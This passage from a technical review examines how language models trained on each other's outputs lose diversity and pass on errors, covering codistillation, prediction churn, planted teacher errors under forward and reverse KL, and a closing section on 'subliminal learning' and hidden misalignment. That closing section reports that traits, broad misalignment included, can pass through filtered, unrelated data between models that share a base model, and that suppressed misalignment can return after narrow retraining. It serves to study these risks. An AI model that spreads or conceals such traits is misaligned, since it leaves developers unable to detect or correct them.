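1. Each peer computes a set of weights over all the peers, itself included, by comparing their internal features. The weights needn't be symmetric, so a weak network can learn a lot from a strong one that mostly ignores it.
2. Each peer learns from the labels and from its own weighted average of the peers' predictions.
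3. The leader learns from the labels and from the plain average of the three peers. It is the only network that the developer keeps.

The distillation term in a peer's loss, taken alone, is smallest when the peer puts all the weight on itself and exchanges nothing with the others. Part of the method's effect is therefore to let peers train less on each other, which would correspond to a smaller b in the linear model.

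The distance between the peers stayed well above that of the other two methods and, with ResNet-110, came close to the upper bound. Averaging the three peers gave an error of 23.45% with ResNet-32 and 19.54% with ResNet-110, slightly better than averaging four networks trained on labels alone. Because the label-only networks were the most diverse and still made a worse ensemble, Chen and colleagues warned that an ensemble needs good members as well as diverse ones.

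Their other tests with ResNet-32 support the warning. The leader's error was 25.63% with learned weights, 26.35% when each peer used a plain average, 26.71% when the peers didn't learn from each other, and 28.24% with random weights. Random weights did worse than no exchange even though they also give every peer a different target.

Chen and colleagues also tested deep mutual learning on CIFAR-10, with fully separate networks. It lowered the average error of a single network for four of five architectures. But when they averaged each group's predictions, the mutually trained groups did worse than groups of separately trained networks, again for four of the five. In a typical case, DenseNet, the error of a single network fell from 6.87% to 6.50%, while the error of the group average rose from 5.54% to 5.83%. Most of the differences are a few tenths of a point over three runs. Similarity between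 the members also can't explain why the mutually trained ResNet-32 group had a higher error when averaged (6.41%) than its members had individually (6.18%).

### Prediction churn, or why engineers wanted agreement

Retraining a network on the same data hardly changes its overall accuracy but changes many of its individual predictions, an effect called prediction churn. Churn is a nuisance for anyone who runs a service. For example, a hospital that updates a disease detector doesn't want some patients' results to change merely because the new version started from different random weights.

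Anil and colleagues proposed codistillation as a way to make predictions differ less between training runs. They trained networks on Criteo advertising data to predict whether people would click. The predictions of two separately trained networks differed by 0.029 on average. When they trained two networks together in each run and kept one, the kept networks from different runs differed by 0.019, about 35% less. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks in each run reduced the difference to 0.022. The codistilled network also predicted clicks slightly better than a network trained alone.

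This useful effect also reduces disagreement within a group, because the random part of a network's error differs between peers as well as between runs, and the pull towards the average shrinks both differences.

Churn probably understates the loss of diversity within the group, though. In the linear model with two peers and a = b = 1, r is 1/3, so the difference between peers falls by two thirds. The variance of each network's random error falls only from 1 to 1/2 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 0.56, so the typical difference between runs shrinks by a quarter. Even if an unlimited pull made the peers identical, the difference between runs would shrink by only 29%, because each run draws fresh random errors. Anil and colleagues' figure of 35% is compatible with that limit, given uncertainties in the measured differences of about 0.001 for ordinary networks and 0.002 for codistilled ones. They compared networks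 from separate runs, so the gap between two peers that had taught each other could have been much smaller than the 0.019 they measured.

Anil and colleagues suggested that networks might become too similar too quickly if each learned from all the others, and that a ring, in which each network learns from a neighbour, might be worth trying.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured churn as the share of test images on which two networks from separate runs predict different classes. They used a version of codistillation that adds forward and reverse KL together, and repeated each experiment ten times. They also reported churn separately for images a network got right and images it got wrong, which makes it possible to calculate how often two runs give the same wrong answer and how often an answer is wrong when both runs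 agree on it. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for ordinary training first and codistillation second.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Same wrong answer in both runs | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 → 94.6 | 5.7 → 4.3 | 2.8 → 3.4 | 3.0 → 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 → 76.6 | 26.8 → 17.7 | 8.4 → 12.7 | 11.4 → 15.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 → 76.7 | 15.2 → 11.5 | 13.3 → 15.7 | 15.6 → 17.8 |
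| iNaturalist | 61.0 → 61.6 | 27.0 → 21.7 | 17.8 → 21.3 | 24.4 → 27.2 |
| SVHN | 87.2 → 89.6 | 14.3 → 8.5 | 3.8 → 5.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 |

Codistillation raised accuracy on all five datasets, which makes it the better choice for a developer who needs only one network. But it also made agreement between two runs weaker evidence of a correct answer on every dataset. The change was largest on CIFAR-100. When an ordinary network misclassified an image there, a retrained one gave the same wrong class 31% of the time. With codistillation, this rose to 54%, so comparing two networks would miss many mistakes that it would have caught before.

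Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found larger cuts in churn, but also lower accuracy on some data. They trained small classifiers on nine chemistry datasets, drawing a new random sample from the training data, with replacement, for each retraining. Two classifiers trained this way differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

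They then trained networks in pairs, giving each network its own sample and penalising differences between the two networks' predictions, and averaged each pair at test time. Compared with a single ordinary network, this cut churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. Averaging two networks reduces churn even without the penalty, so pairs trained without it are a fairer comparison. The penalised pairs had a median of 45% less churn than those pairs.

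Under the linear model, there would have been no further cut, because the exchange leaves the pair's average unchanged. The penalty evidently changed what the two networks learned together. It had 300 times the weight of the label loss, so the networks may simply have fitted their labels less closely.

The accuracy results fit that explanation. On a dataset for predicting whether porous crystals withstand heat, churn fell from 21.8% to 7.7%, but accuracy also fell by 7.1 points. When Prastalo and Jablonka tuned the weight for this dataset, they chose about 15 instead of 300, which restored the accuracy and still kept churn 9.2 points below ordinary training. Codistillation on separate parts of the data, as Anil and colleagues used it, reduced churn the most on most datasets but lost more than 5 points of accuracy on two of them.

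Pretrained networks were even more sensitive. The weight of 300 lowered one pretrained image network's accuracy by 26 points, while a weight of 10 preserved it. Forks are pretrained by definition, so a peer weight that worked for networks trained from scratch could seriously harm them. Prastalo and Jablonka also caution that "low churn is not correctness", since a model that is consistently wrong has no churn either.

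### Language models that train on pooled text

The evidence on language models is less direct. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) asked whether a group of models that repeatedly trains on its own output does better with few members or many. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. Every model in a group started as a copy of the same small pretrained model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, and went through ten rounds of training.

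1. Each model trains on an equal share of the group's text. In the first round this is original text from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and no two models get the same part.
2. Each model writes continuations for its own fixed set of passages.
3. Hodel and West pool and shuffle everything that the models wrote, and deal it out in equal shares for the next round.

The models were scored by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on original text that none of them had trained on. The single model did best at first because the original training text wasn't split among several models, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Averaged from the first round, its perplexity was the lowest up to round three for OPT-125m and round two for GPT-2. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four was best. The group of sixteen started badly and improved over time. With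 a version of OPT almost three times as large, the group of sixteen was best over the ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

One could take this as a measurement of how diversity protects a group, but Hodel and West set the diversity and never measured it. They define it with a formula from ecology:

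D = exp(−Σ w · ln w)

where w is each model's share of the group. With equal shares, D is just the number of models. Sixteen models that had become identical would still score 16. One would expect these models to become more alike, because after the first round they all train on random portions of the same pool, but perplexity can't confirm it.

The group size also changes how much each model trains. A member of the group of sixteen sees a sixteenth of the text in each round, so bad text has less chance to degrade it. Hodel and West accept that this partly explains the results, but argue that a model also learns more from another model's text than from its own. In their further tests, neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the results alone. A developer with several forks can still benefit over many rounds from training each fork on different data, even if this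 lowers quality in the first round. This doesn't show that the forks' outputs will stay independent.

### Twenty students of one teacher

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) came closer to measuring how alike language models become, although its students learned from a teacher and not from each other. Cui and Pei distilled 20 students from one teacher, starting them all from the same weights and training them on the same teacher outputs. They sampled 20 responses from each model, turned every response into a vector that represents its meaning, and compared each student's average vector with the teacher's. All 20 students were close to the teacher, and the spread among them was too small to see in the paper's plot.

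Two students could be equally close to the teacher and still differ from each other, and an average over 20 responses hides differences between single answers. More importantly, the students had almost no opportunity to become different, because Cui and Pei fixed every source of randomness in the training. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues did the same with an image classifier on CIFAR-10, churn (the share of predictions that differ between runs) fell from 8.0% to zero on CPUs. It was still 3.7% on GPUs, because tiny numerical differences between runs grew during training.

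The result is a limiting case, but a developer can easily reach it. If someone forks a base model 20 times and trains every fork on the same file of teacher outputs, the forks lose most of the differences that would make a second opinion useful.

Differences in starting weights seem to contribute most to diversity between models. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, giving all runs the same starting weights lowered churn from 8.0% to 5.7%, while giving them only the same order of data lowered it to 7.9%. Cui and Pei found that small random changes to the starting weights of DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, made the students differ substantially more from each other. Some of that difference may reflect damage, since random changes can spoil trained weights, and the students also moved away from the teacher. Making the teacher's responses more random, with the starting weights fixed, didn't increase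 the spread between students. Forks share their starting weights by definition, so they begin without the source of difference that had the largest effect in both experiments.

### Variety within a model and diversity between models

A group of models can give varied answers without any diversity between the models, because each model may vary its own answers. Suppose two assistants always answer that a bridge opened in 1931 and two others always answer 1932. In a second group, each of the four assistants gives either year half the time. If we pool many answers from each group, both pools contain the two years in about equal numbers. But only the first group has diversity between models, because the four assistants in the second are interchangeable.

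When only two answers are possible, the total variety splits exactly into these two parts. If model i gives 1931 the probability p_i, and m is the average of the p_i, then

m · (1 − m) = average of p_i · (1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

The left side is the variety in the pooled answers. On the right, the first term is the variety within the models and the second is the diversity between them. The group with two opinions gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25, and the interchangeable assistants give 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. To tell the groups apart, an evaluator has to ask each model the same question several times and keep each model's answers separate.

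In the linear model, when the models train on each other's predictions without labels, diversity between them becomes variety within each one. Something similar happened in the ImageNet experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, where codistillation made the predictions of separate runs more alike and made each network spread its probability more widely. A developer who monitors only how varied the answers are could therefore miss the loss of diversity between models.

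Distillation from sampled text can reduce the variety within a model too. A common shortcut is to train the student on one sampled teacher response per prompt. If the teacher sometimes answers 1931 and sometimes 1932, the student trains on only one of those years. In a test with ten DistilGPT2 students, Cui and Pei found that the students' own answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. The effect isn't consistent, since the 20 students in their other experiment varied very slightly more than their teacher. If every student trains on the same sampled response, the group can lose variety both within each model and between models. If each student gets its own sample, some may learn 1931 and others 1932, so the group keeps both answers even though each student gives only one.

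One way to counter the narrowing is to sample several responses for each prompt. When Cui and Pei sampled three instead of one, the students' answers came closer to the correct ones, and their variability matched the teacher's somewhat better, though still weakly. But the students differed from one another about as much as before. The spread between them in how close their answers were to the correct ones was 0.016, compared with 0.015 with one response.

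## Which teacher errors a student picks up under each training objective

In the linear model, the pull on a student depends only on the gap between its error and its teacher's. In experiments with language models, the direction of the KL divergence used in the loss also matters. Two students trained with different directions, but with the same teacher, prompts and number of training steps, can end up with one making the teacher's error about as often as the teacher does and the other never making it. In these experiments a fixed teacher trains a student, so they don't directly describe models that teach each other.

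### An error planted in the teacher

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in teachers and measured how often the students picked them up. In their main task, a model receives eight items, such as products that might match a shopping query, and returns a JSON list with an identifier and a score for each. They fine-tuned each teacher on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then stopped early in 19% to 22% of their sampled answers, but the students did so at most once in 808 samples. The error depends on a single token, the one after the seventh item that either ends the list or continues it.

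The students came from four model families and trained for 42 steps of 128 prompts. In both main versions the student wrote the text, and only the training signal differed. The reverse-KL version scored only the tokens the student wrote. The forward-KL version sampled one token from the teacher at each position in the student's text and trained the student towards it. The table gives the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points.

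| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with reverse KL | Rise with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

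Forward KL raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points and reverse KL by less than 0.05. Control runs ruled out several simple explanations for the small effect of reverse KL. The training budget was long enough, since ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, with the same Qwen3 student, prompts and number of steps, raised the error rate by 10.1 points. Reverse KL also reduced the gap to the teacher on all other tokens by 8.8%, mostly on the scores in the list, so the student was learning from it. Small steps didn't explain the result either. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the weights slightly more per step than forward KL did, but it raised the error rate by only 0.1 points in one set of runs and 0.9 in another, against 22.9 with forward KL.

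In these tests, the student avoided the error without losing any of the teacher's skill. For each of the 21 forward-KL checkpoints with an error rate of 5% or more, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL checkpoint with similar or better task quality and a much lower error rate.

The same contrast appeared with a repeated identifier in the list and with two errors in SQL, a database query language. In one of the SQL tests, the teacher's query sometimes requested two results instead of the correct one. This error is more like a wrong date than a shortened list is, because the query still runs and its form doesn't reveal the mistake. After 84 steps, the forward-KL students made this error in 12.8% of the relevant samples, close to the teacher's rate of 12.9%. The reverse-KL students never made it, even after 210 steps.

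A student can also learn to make errors in the same places as its teacher without learning the same wrong answers. Li and colleagues trained one teacher to replace the seventh identifier with an invented string of ten tokens. In 12.3% of its samples, the student trained with forward KL wrote an identifier that was not in the input, but it never wrote the teacher's string. It had learned the first wrong token, and it could learn the later ones only from text in which it had already written the first. In a group of models, this would produce different wrong answers to the same questions, which are easier to notice than identical ones.

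### Why reverse KL gives a rare error so little push

Suppose the student closes the list after the seventh item with probability p and the teacher with probability q. The easiest quantity to follow is the log-odds, logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the difference between the student's scores for the closing and the continuing token.

With reverse KL, the training signal for a token is A = ln(teacher) − ln(student), and it arrives only when the student writes that token. Averaged over many samples, each token's score therefore moves in proportion to its own probability times the difference between its A and the average A. For the closing token, that difference is (1 − p) · (logit q − logit p), so its score moves by p · (1 − p) · (logit q − logit p). The continuing token's score moves by the same amount in the other direction, which doubles the effect on the log-odds. With η as the learning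 rate,

change in log-odds with reverse KL = 2η · p · (1 − p) · (logit q − logit p)

With forward KL, the student trains towards the teacher's choice whatever it would have written itself. The closing token's score moves by q − p and the continuing token's by the opposite amount, so

change in log-odds with forward KL = 2η · (q − p)

For a teacher with q = 0.2 and η = 1, these give the following changes.

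| Student's probability of the error, p | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

At p = 0.0007, a student trained with reverse KL writes the closing token about once in 1,400 answers. That answer gives a strong signal, since ln(0.2/0.0007) is 5.7, but the others give almost none. On average, the forward KL update is about 50 times as large as the reverse KL update, compared with 6 times at p = 0.01. Both updates are zero only when p equals q, so reverse KL has the same end point as forward KL but takes longer to reach it. These students could match their teacher exactly, so the usual description of reverse KL as mode-seeking, which concerns students that can't, doesn't explain this result.

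Li and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment to the student) only at the decisions where the error can occur, after the seventh item. In the Qwen3 student's text, these decisions accounted for about 0.1% of the total gradient with reverse KL and 5% to 14% with forward KL. The researchers enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at these decisions to the size it would have had with forward KL, without changing its direction. After 42 steps, the Qwen3 student closed the list early in 20% of its samples and the Llama student in 24%, compared with 0.05% and zero without the change.

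They then shrank the forward-KL gradient at the error decision to its size under reverse KL. This stopped the transfer in the Llama student but only halved it in the Qwen3 student, to 8.8 points. In the Qwen3 student, forward-KL training on other tokens evidently also moved the decision.

Small changes to the training objective can remove reverse KL's protection against teacher errors. On Qwen3, multiplying the reverse-KL gradient at the error decision by three raised the error rate by 7.2 points in 42 steps. A loss of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL raised it by 9.6 points. Developers who add a small forward-KL term for other reasons should therefore expect rare errors to transfer.

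The equation is less reliable for the speed of the change than for its direction and end point, and Li and colleagues use it only for the latter two. For a student that almost never makes the error at the start, it predicts a rise of 1.7 points in 42 steps, but they found none. It also predicts no transfer in 210 steps, but some students picked up the error in that time. Across the 1,424 lists they compared, the change in log-odds hardly depended on the student's starting probability for the list. The equation treats every decision as if it had its own adjustable scores, whereas in a real model all decisions share the same weights, so training on one changes the others.

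### When reverse KL does pass the error on

With longer training, reverse KL copied the error into some students. Over 210 steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 runs acquired it and ended at 17% to 20%, near the teacher's rate, while the other 5 stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the same training recipe can produce students with or without the error. On the same task, 2 of 8 Olmo 3 runs and 1 of 24 Llama runs rose to about the teacher's rate. Li and colleagues could not explain why Llama acquired the error less often.

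A student picks up an error much faster if it already makes that error occasionally. Li and colleagues prepared Qwen3 students with different starting rates and gave each the usual 42 steps of reverse KL. On average, the error rate rose by 1.0 point from a starting rate of 0.05% and by 11.7 points from 0.11%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the faster increase began at a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%. Such low rates are easy to miss. If a student makes an error in 0.11% of its answers, a developer who samples 800 answers has a 41% chance of not seeing it.

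A student can also pick up an error it has never made, through a related decision that it makes often. Li and colleagues built a Qwen3 student that tended to run past the end of the list but never closed it early. The teacher ended the list after the eighth item, where this student often continued, so reverse KL pushed the student strongly towards closing. That removed the overrun, but the student also began to close the list after the seventh item in 9.0% of its samples. A clean teacher, which never closed early, removed the overrun just as well without introducing the new error, so the early closing depended on the first teacher's error.

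Training recipes that use extrapolation amplify errors that have already spread. Extrapolation rewards the student for going further than its teacher, measured from the student's own starting checkpoint. In the student that ran past the end of the list, extrapolation raised the rate of early closing from 9.0% to 94.6%. A Qwen3 student's error rate started at 1.3% and rose by 19.8 points with plain reverse KL and by 48.1 points with extrapolation, which took it well above its teacher's rate. Extrapolation mostly had no effect on errors that hadn't spread, though one Qwen3.5-0.8B run acquired the error with it.

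The delay might not last through a training run of realistic size. In a mathematics experiment, Li and colleagues used a budget about 57 times larger, counting learning rate, prompts and steps together. They tracked phrases typical of the teacher but absent from the student's 1,024 starting samples. After 30 steps of reverse KL, the student's use of the median phrase had moved 97% of the way to the teacher's. This isn't a direct test of the same effect, because most of the phrases were made of words the student already used, so it may have been closer to writing them than the sample suggested. Its answers also became much longer. Still, a developer can't assume that reverse KL will keep a rare error out over a long run.

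### Weaknesses that pass through correct answers

Developers often train a student only on the teacher's correct answers. This removes visible mistakes, but *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) found that a student can still pick up a weakness from such data. The paper measured recoverability, a model's ability to return to a problem after a distraction. The test takes a problem the model can solve, cuts off its reasoning partway and inserts part of its reasoning about a different problem. The model then continues, and the score is the share of problems it still gets right.

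Good results on ordinary tests didn't predict the ability to recover. Of the 15 models that Li and Goyal tested, AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but it recovered in only 33.4% of cases. QwQ-32B averaged 80.5% and recovered in 79.7% of cases, and Qwen3-32B averaged 81.0% and recovered in 71.8%.

Li and Goyal used these three models as teachers, training Qwen2.5 students of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct solutions from one teacher at a time. The students of all three teachers reached similar benchmark scores, but after 300 training steps AM-Thinking-32B's students were significantly worse at recovering. Since the training solutions were all correct, Li and Goyal concluded that the weakness comes from the teacher's style of reasoning. That is plausible, but only one of the three teachers was weak, so the experiment can't show which feature of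 its style is responsible.

Reinforcement learning later closed the gap, raising recoverability in the students of AM-Thinking-32B by 15.3% to 28.9%, with a smaller gain on the benchmark. Li and Goyal suggest that a student trained on successful solutions never sees how to recover from a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering. In terms of the linear model, the reward comes from outside the teacher, so it can correct an error that the teacher's data can't.

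### Students that don't match their teachers

Many students distilled with forward KL, or on text from the teacher, remain quite different from their teachers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sound and text to find out how much of a teacher's behaviour its students acquire. They combined forward KL with the ordinary label loss, setting the teacher's share α to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

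Two networks trained on the same data agree on many inputs even without distillation, so Mason-Williams and colleagues compared each student with two controls. One was a network with the teacher's or student's usual architecture, trained on the labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other was trained with a fake teacher that assigned equal probability to every class. They counted a student's agreement with its teacher as transfer only if it exceeded that of both controls.

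Distillation often made students only slightly more likely to agree with their teachers. On TinyImageNet, students with the same architecture as their teacher disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for the control trained on labels alone. A smaller student disagreed with its larger teacher on 49.7%, compared with 49.8% for the control. The fake teacher often produced the most accurate network, so part of the benefit of distillation seems to come from discouraging overconfidence rather than from what the teacher has learned.

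The results also depended on how well the teacher had memorised its training data. The TinyImageNet teachers classified 99.98% of their training images correctly, so their predictions on those images added little to the labels. They made errors on new images, but the students never saw these errors during training. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teachers on randomly altered images, accuracy on the training set fell to 84% and accuracy on new images rose. The teachers' outputs then carried more information, some of it wrong, and students disagreed with their teacher on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.5% for the closest control.

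Where transfer was clear, the student's agreement with the teacher rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. In a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, agreement rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 points where it was right. The imbalance grew with α and with the size of the student. As the student's width increased from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the extra agreement rose by a factor of about 2.4 on right answers and more than 5 on wrong answers.

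Independently trained networks already agree on many correct answers because those answers are correct, so agreement has more room to rise on wrong answers. A larger rise there therefore doesn't show that networks prefer to learn mistakes. Whatever the explanation, distillation can remove disagreement mainly where it would have helped someone find mistakes. The language models in this study also became slightly more accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

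Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained a teacher on a version of the Shakespeare text with a deliberate error added, and report that distillation copied this error into the students. Together with the planted errors of Li and colleagues, this shows that a student can copy a mistake its teacher makes regularly on the training data, even when their overall agreement is low.

Large language models show the same mixture. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which students performed well on new data even though their predictions differed substantially from the teacher's. How closely they agreed depended on the training data and the optimisation procedure. The paper adds that a student can match its teacher on standard measures and still be less truthful, so a student may have errors that its teacher never made.

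### Imitation error and true error

The distillation loss measures how closely a student imitates its teacher, and developers often use it to follow the progress of training. It can't show whether the teacher is right. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, separate the two questions in a theoretical model with three parties: the true function t₀, the teacher t and the student s. They define

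imitation error = ½ · average of (t − s)²

true error = ½ · average of (t₀ − s)²

All three are small networks with one hidden layer, and each outputs a scaled sum of its hidden units. The true function contains a factor that the teacher can't represent, and Hara and Hino call that factor's strength δ. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs.

They prove that δ affects neither the student's training nor its imitation error, because the missing factor never appears in the teacher's outputs. But the true error rises steadily with δ, and it rises faster when the true function is more complex. Two tasks could therefore produce identical training curves while the student does well on one and badly on the other.

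The gap between the two errors follows from simple algebra:

true error − imitation error = teacher's own error + average of (t₀ − t) · (t − s)

In the bridge example, the true probability of 1931 is 0, and the teacher gives it 0.8. If the student reaches 0.8, its imitation error is 0 and its true error is 0.32, the same as the teacher's. If the student stops at 0.5, its imitation error is 0.045 and its true error is 0.125. The last term is then −0.24, because imitating the teacher imperfectly kept the student closer to the truth. Low agreement with a teacher can therefore be an advantage, but it can also mean that the student has added errors of its own.

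Hara and Hino use the gap between imitation error and true error to distinguish two kinds of failure. If both errors are high, the student may be too small, and a larger one could help. If the imitation error is low but the true error is high, the student already matches the teacher closely, and only a better teacher or another source of information will help. A developer needs answers that don't come from the teacher to tell these cases apart.

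Hara and Hino's teacher makes systematic errors, so their analysis models common errors. They mention earlier theoretical work on simpler, linear networks in which a student became more accurate than an imperfect teacher because random deviations in the teaching signal partly averaged out. A factor missing from every teaching signal can't average out this way. Hara and Hino's analysis covers only toy networks, so it is better evidence for the distinction than for the size of the gap in a language model.

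### What this suggests for models that teach each other

None of these experiments had two models teach each other, so the rest is inference. Codistillation and deep mutual learning both use forward KL or its cross-entropy equivalent, so an error that one model makes regularly should spread quickly to peers that have never made it. Mutual distillation that uses reverse KL on text the student generates should spread the error more slowly.

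Reverse KL might remove errors faster than it spreads them. In the experiment with the overrunning lists, a clean teacher removed a frequent error from its student within 42 steps, whereas a teacher with a planted error usually failed to pass it on in that time. If two forks taught each other, the fork that made the error might therefore lose it before the other acquired it.

For example, suppose one fork gives the wrong year, 1931, a probability of 0.2, the other gives it 0.0007, and each trains only on the other. With reverse KL, the first fork's log-odds initially fall at a rate of 1.9, while the second's rise at 0.008. Following the two equations until the forks agree gives a shared probability of 0.0014. With forward KL, the two rates are equal and opposite, and the forks meet at 0.013. The linear model, which moves probabilities directly instead of log-odds, would have put both at 0.10.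 These values show a tendency at most, because they depend on the forks' relative speeds, the part of the equation that Li and colleagues found unreliable.

The same tendency would be harmful if 1931 were the correct year. The fork that gave 1931 a probability of 0.2 would then lose most of that probability, because the other fork put a high probability on a wrong year. Li and colleagues tested only errors and leave open whether reverse KL also delays rare good behaviour.

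The favourable case also requires one of the forks to be free of the error. Forks often inherit a slight tendency towards the same error from their base model. If both have done so, the starting rate may already be high enough for reverse KL to amplify the error as soon as one fork makes it regularly. Repeated rounds of distillation would add to the risk, because each round starts from the weights the last one left. An error that rose from 0.01% to 0.2% in the first round would still look negligible when that round ended, but it could spread within a few dozen steps of the second.

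## How a shared lineage passes errors between forks

Forks of the same model inherit the same errors, and their shared origin also affects what they learn from each other's outputs. In several experiments, student models picked up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. With some training methods, this transfer worked best when both models had started from the same weights.

### What survives in copied weights

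It is hard to say how much of an inherited error survives further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the writing style of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, through two generations of models. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher of two smaller models, which other groups later used as the starting point for twelve public models. Those groups trained ten of the twelve by reward or self-play, with no new text from DeepSeek-R1, and the other two on more of its text.

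Jang and colleagues replaced every word in a model's answers with its part of speech, counted sequences of three to five of these, and compared the counts with those of ten possible teachers. They adjusted the scores because some candidates write so conventionally that they resemble every model. DeepSeek-R1 was the closest match for both parents and all twelve descendants, on mathematics problems and in conversation. It was not the closest match for the two base models that preceded the distillation, so the style almost certainly came from the teacher's text and persisted in the descendants.

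The style didn't consistently get stronger, though. It was more distinct in seven of the twelve descendants than in their parents on one set of mathematics problems, but in only three on another set.

The method measures style and deliberately ignores whether an answer is correct, so its results may not apply to errors. There is no obvious reason for rewarding correct answers to change a model's sentence structure, but it does discourage wrong answers in the field it covers. Errors in that field should therefore be less durable than the style. An error about a bridge is more likely to survive in a fork that trains only on mathematics, because nothing in that training penalizes it. Style can also disappear. Jang and colleagues found that after enough fine-tuning on other text, none of the methods they tested could identify an earlier teacher.

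Further training can also hide an inherited tendency without removing it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied this in a small model they trained from scratch on an artificial language. Every task had two coherent types of answer, and they designated one as misaligned.

1. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both types, varying the share of misaligned answers.
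2. They trained it to give only the aligned type, on all tasks.
3. They trained it on misaligned answers again, but for one task in one domain (one kind of input), and measured how far this spread to other domains.

On the easiest task, the pretraining mixture made little difference. On the hardest, misaligned answers in the other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as their share in pretraining went from 32.5% to 100%. Greater misalignment in the retrained domain might explain part of this rise, but not all of it, since the rate elsewhere also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in that domain. Two forks of such a base model could both pass a test after step 2 and then become misaligned again in the same way after a little unlucky training.

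Corrective training can work very well on broad behaviour. Askin and colleagues took large language models that gave harmful answers in many fields and trained them on good answers in just one, and harmful answers nearly disappeared in all of them. The same method probably wouldn't correct the bridge's date. Good financial advice has something in common with good medical advice, but a model can't infer this bridge's date from the correct dates of other bridges.

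Neither study followed a single factual error. A direct test would plant a wrong date in a base model, fork the model, train the forks in separate fields, and ask each fork for the date after every stage. Li and Goyal's recoverability experiment comes somewhat closer to this, with reinforcement learning reducing a reasoning weakness that students had acquired from their teacher.

### Traits in unrelated text

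Forks can also affect each other through their outputs, and removing visible mistakes from those outputs may not prevent it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe what they call subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

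1. They instruct a copy of a language model to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that refers to the trait.
3. A second copy of the model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the second copy for its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

The same thing happened when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was broad misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also had other language models examine the number lists, and none could identify the trait.

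*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 summary by Cloud and colleagues, reports that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Forks share one, so the effect could occur between them. If one fork writes training examples for another, a developer could delete every answer that mentions a bridge and still pass on some of what the first fork has learned about bridges. However, the experiments tested much simpler traits, such as favourite animals and trees. According to Nature Asia, the researchers call these traits simplistic and want further work on complex ones.

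### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem, which Kitkana and Arora (2026) discuss in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. If a student starts from the teacher's initial weights and takes one small gradient step on the teacher's outputs, that step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

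In a simplified version with two scores, let *s* be a model's score for the wrong year, 1931, and *n* its score for writing 87 in a list of numbers. Both depend on the same weights, so training that raises one usually changes the other. A training step of strength ε that raises either score changes the other by ε · c, where c is the same in both directions because it is the dot product of the two scores' gradients.

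1. The teacher learns the wrong year in a step of strength ε. This changes its *n* by ε · c.
2. The student still has the original weights, so its *n* differs from the teacher's by ε · c. Under a squared-error loss with learning rate α, it takes a step of strength α · ε · c to reduce the difference.
3. That step changes the student's *s* by another factor of c.

The result is

change in the student's score for 1931 = α · ε · c²

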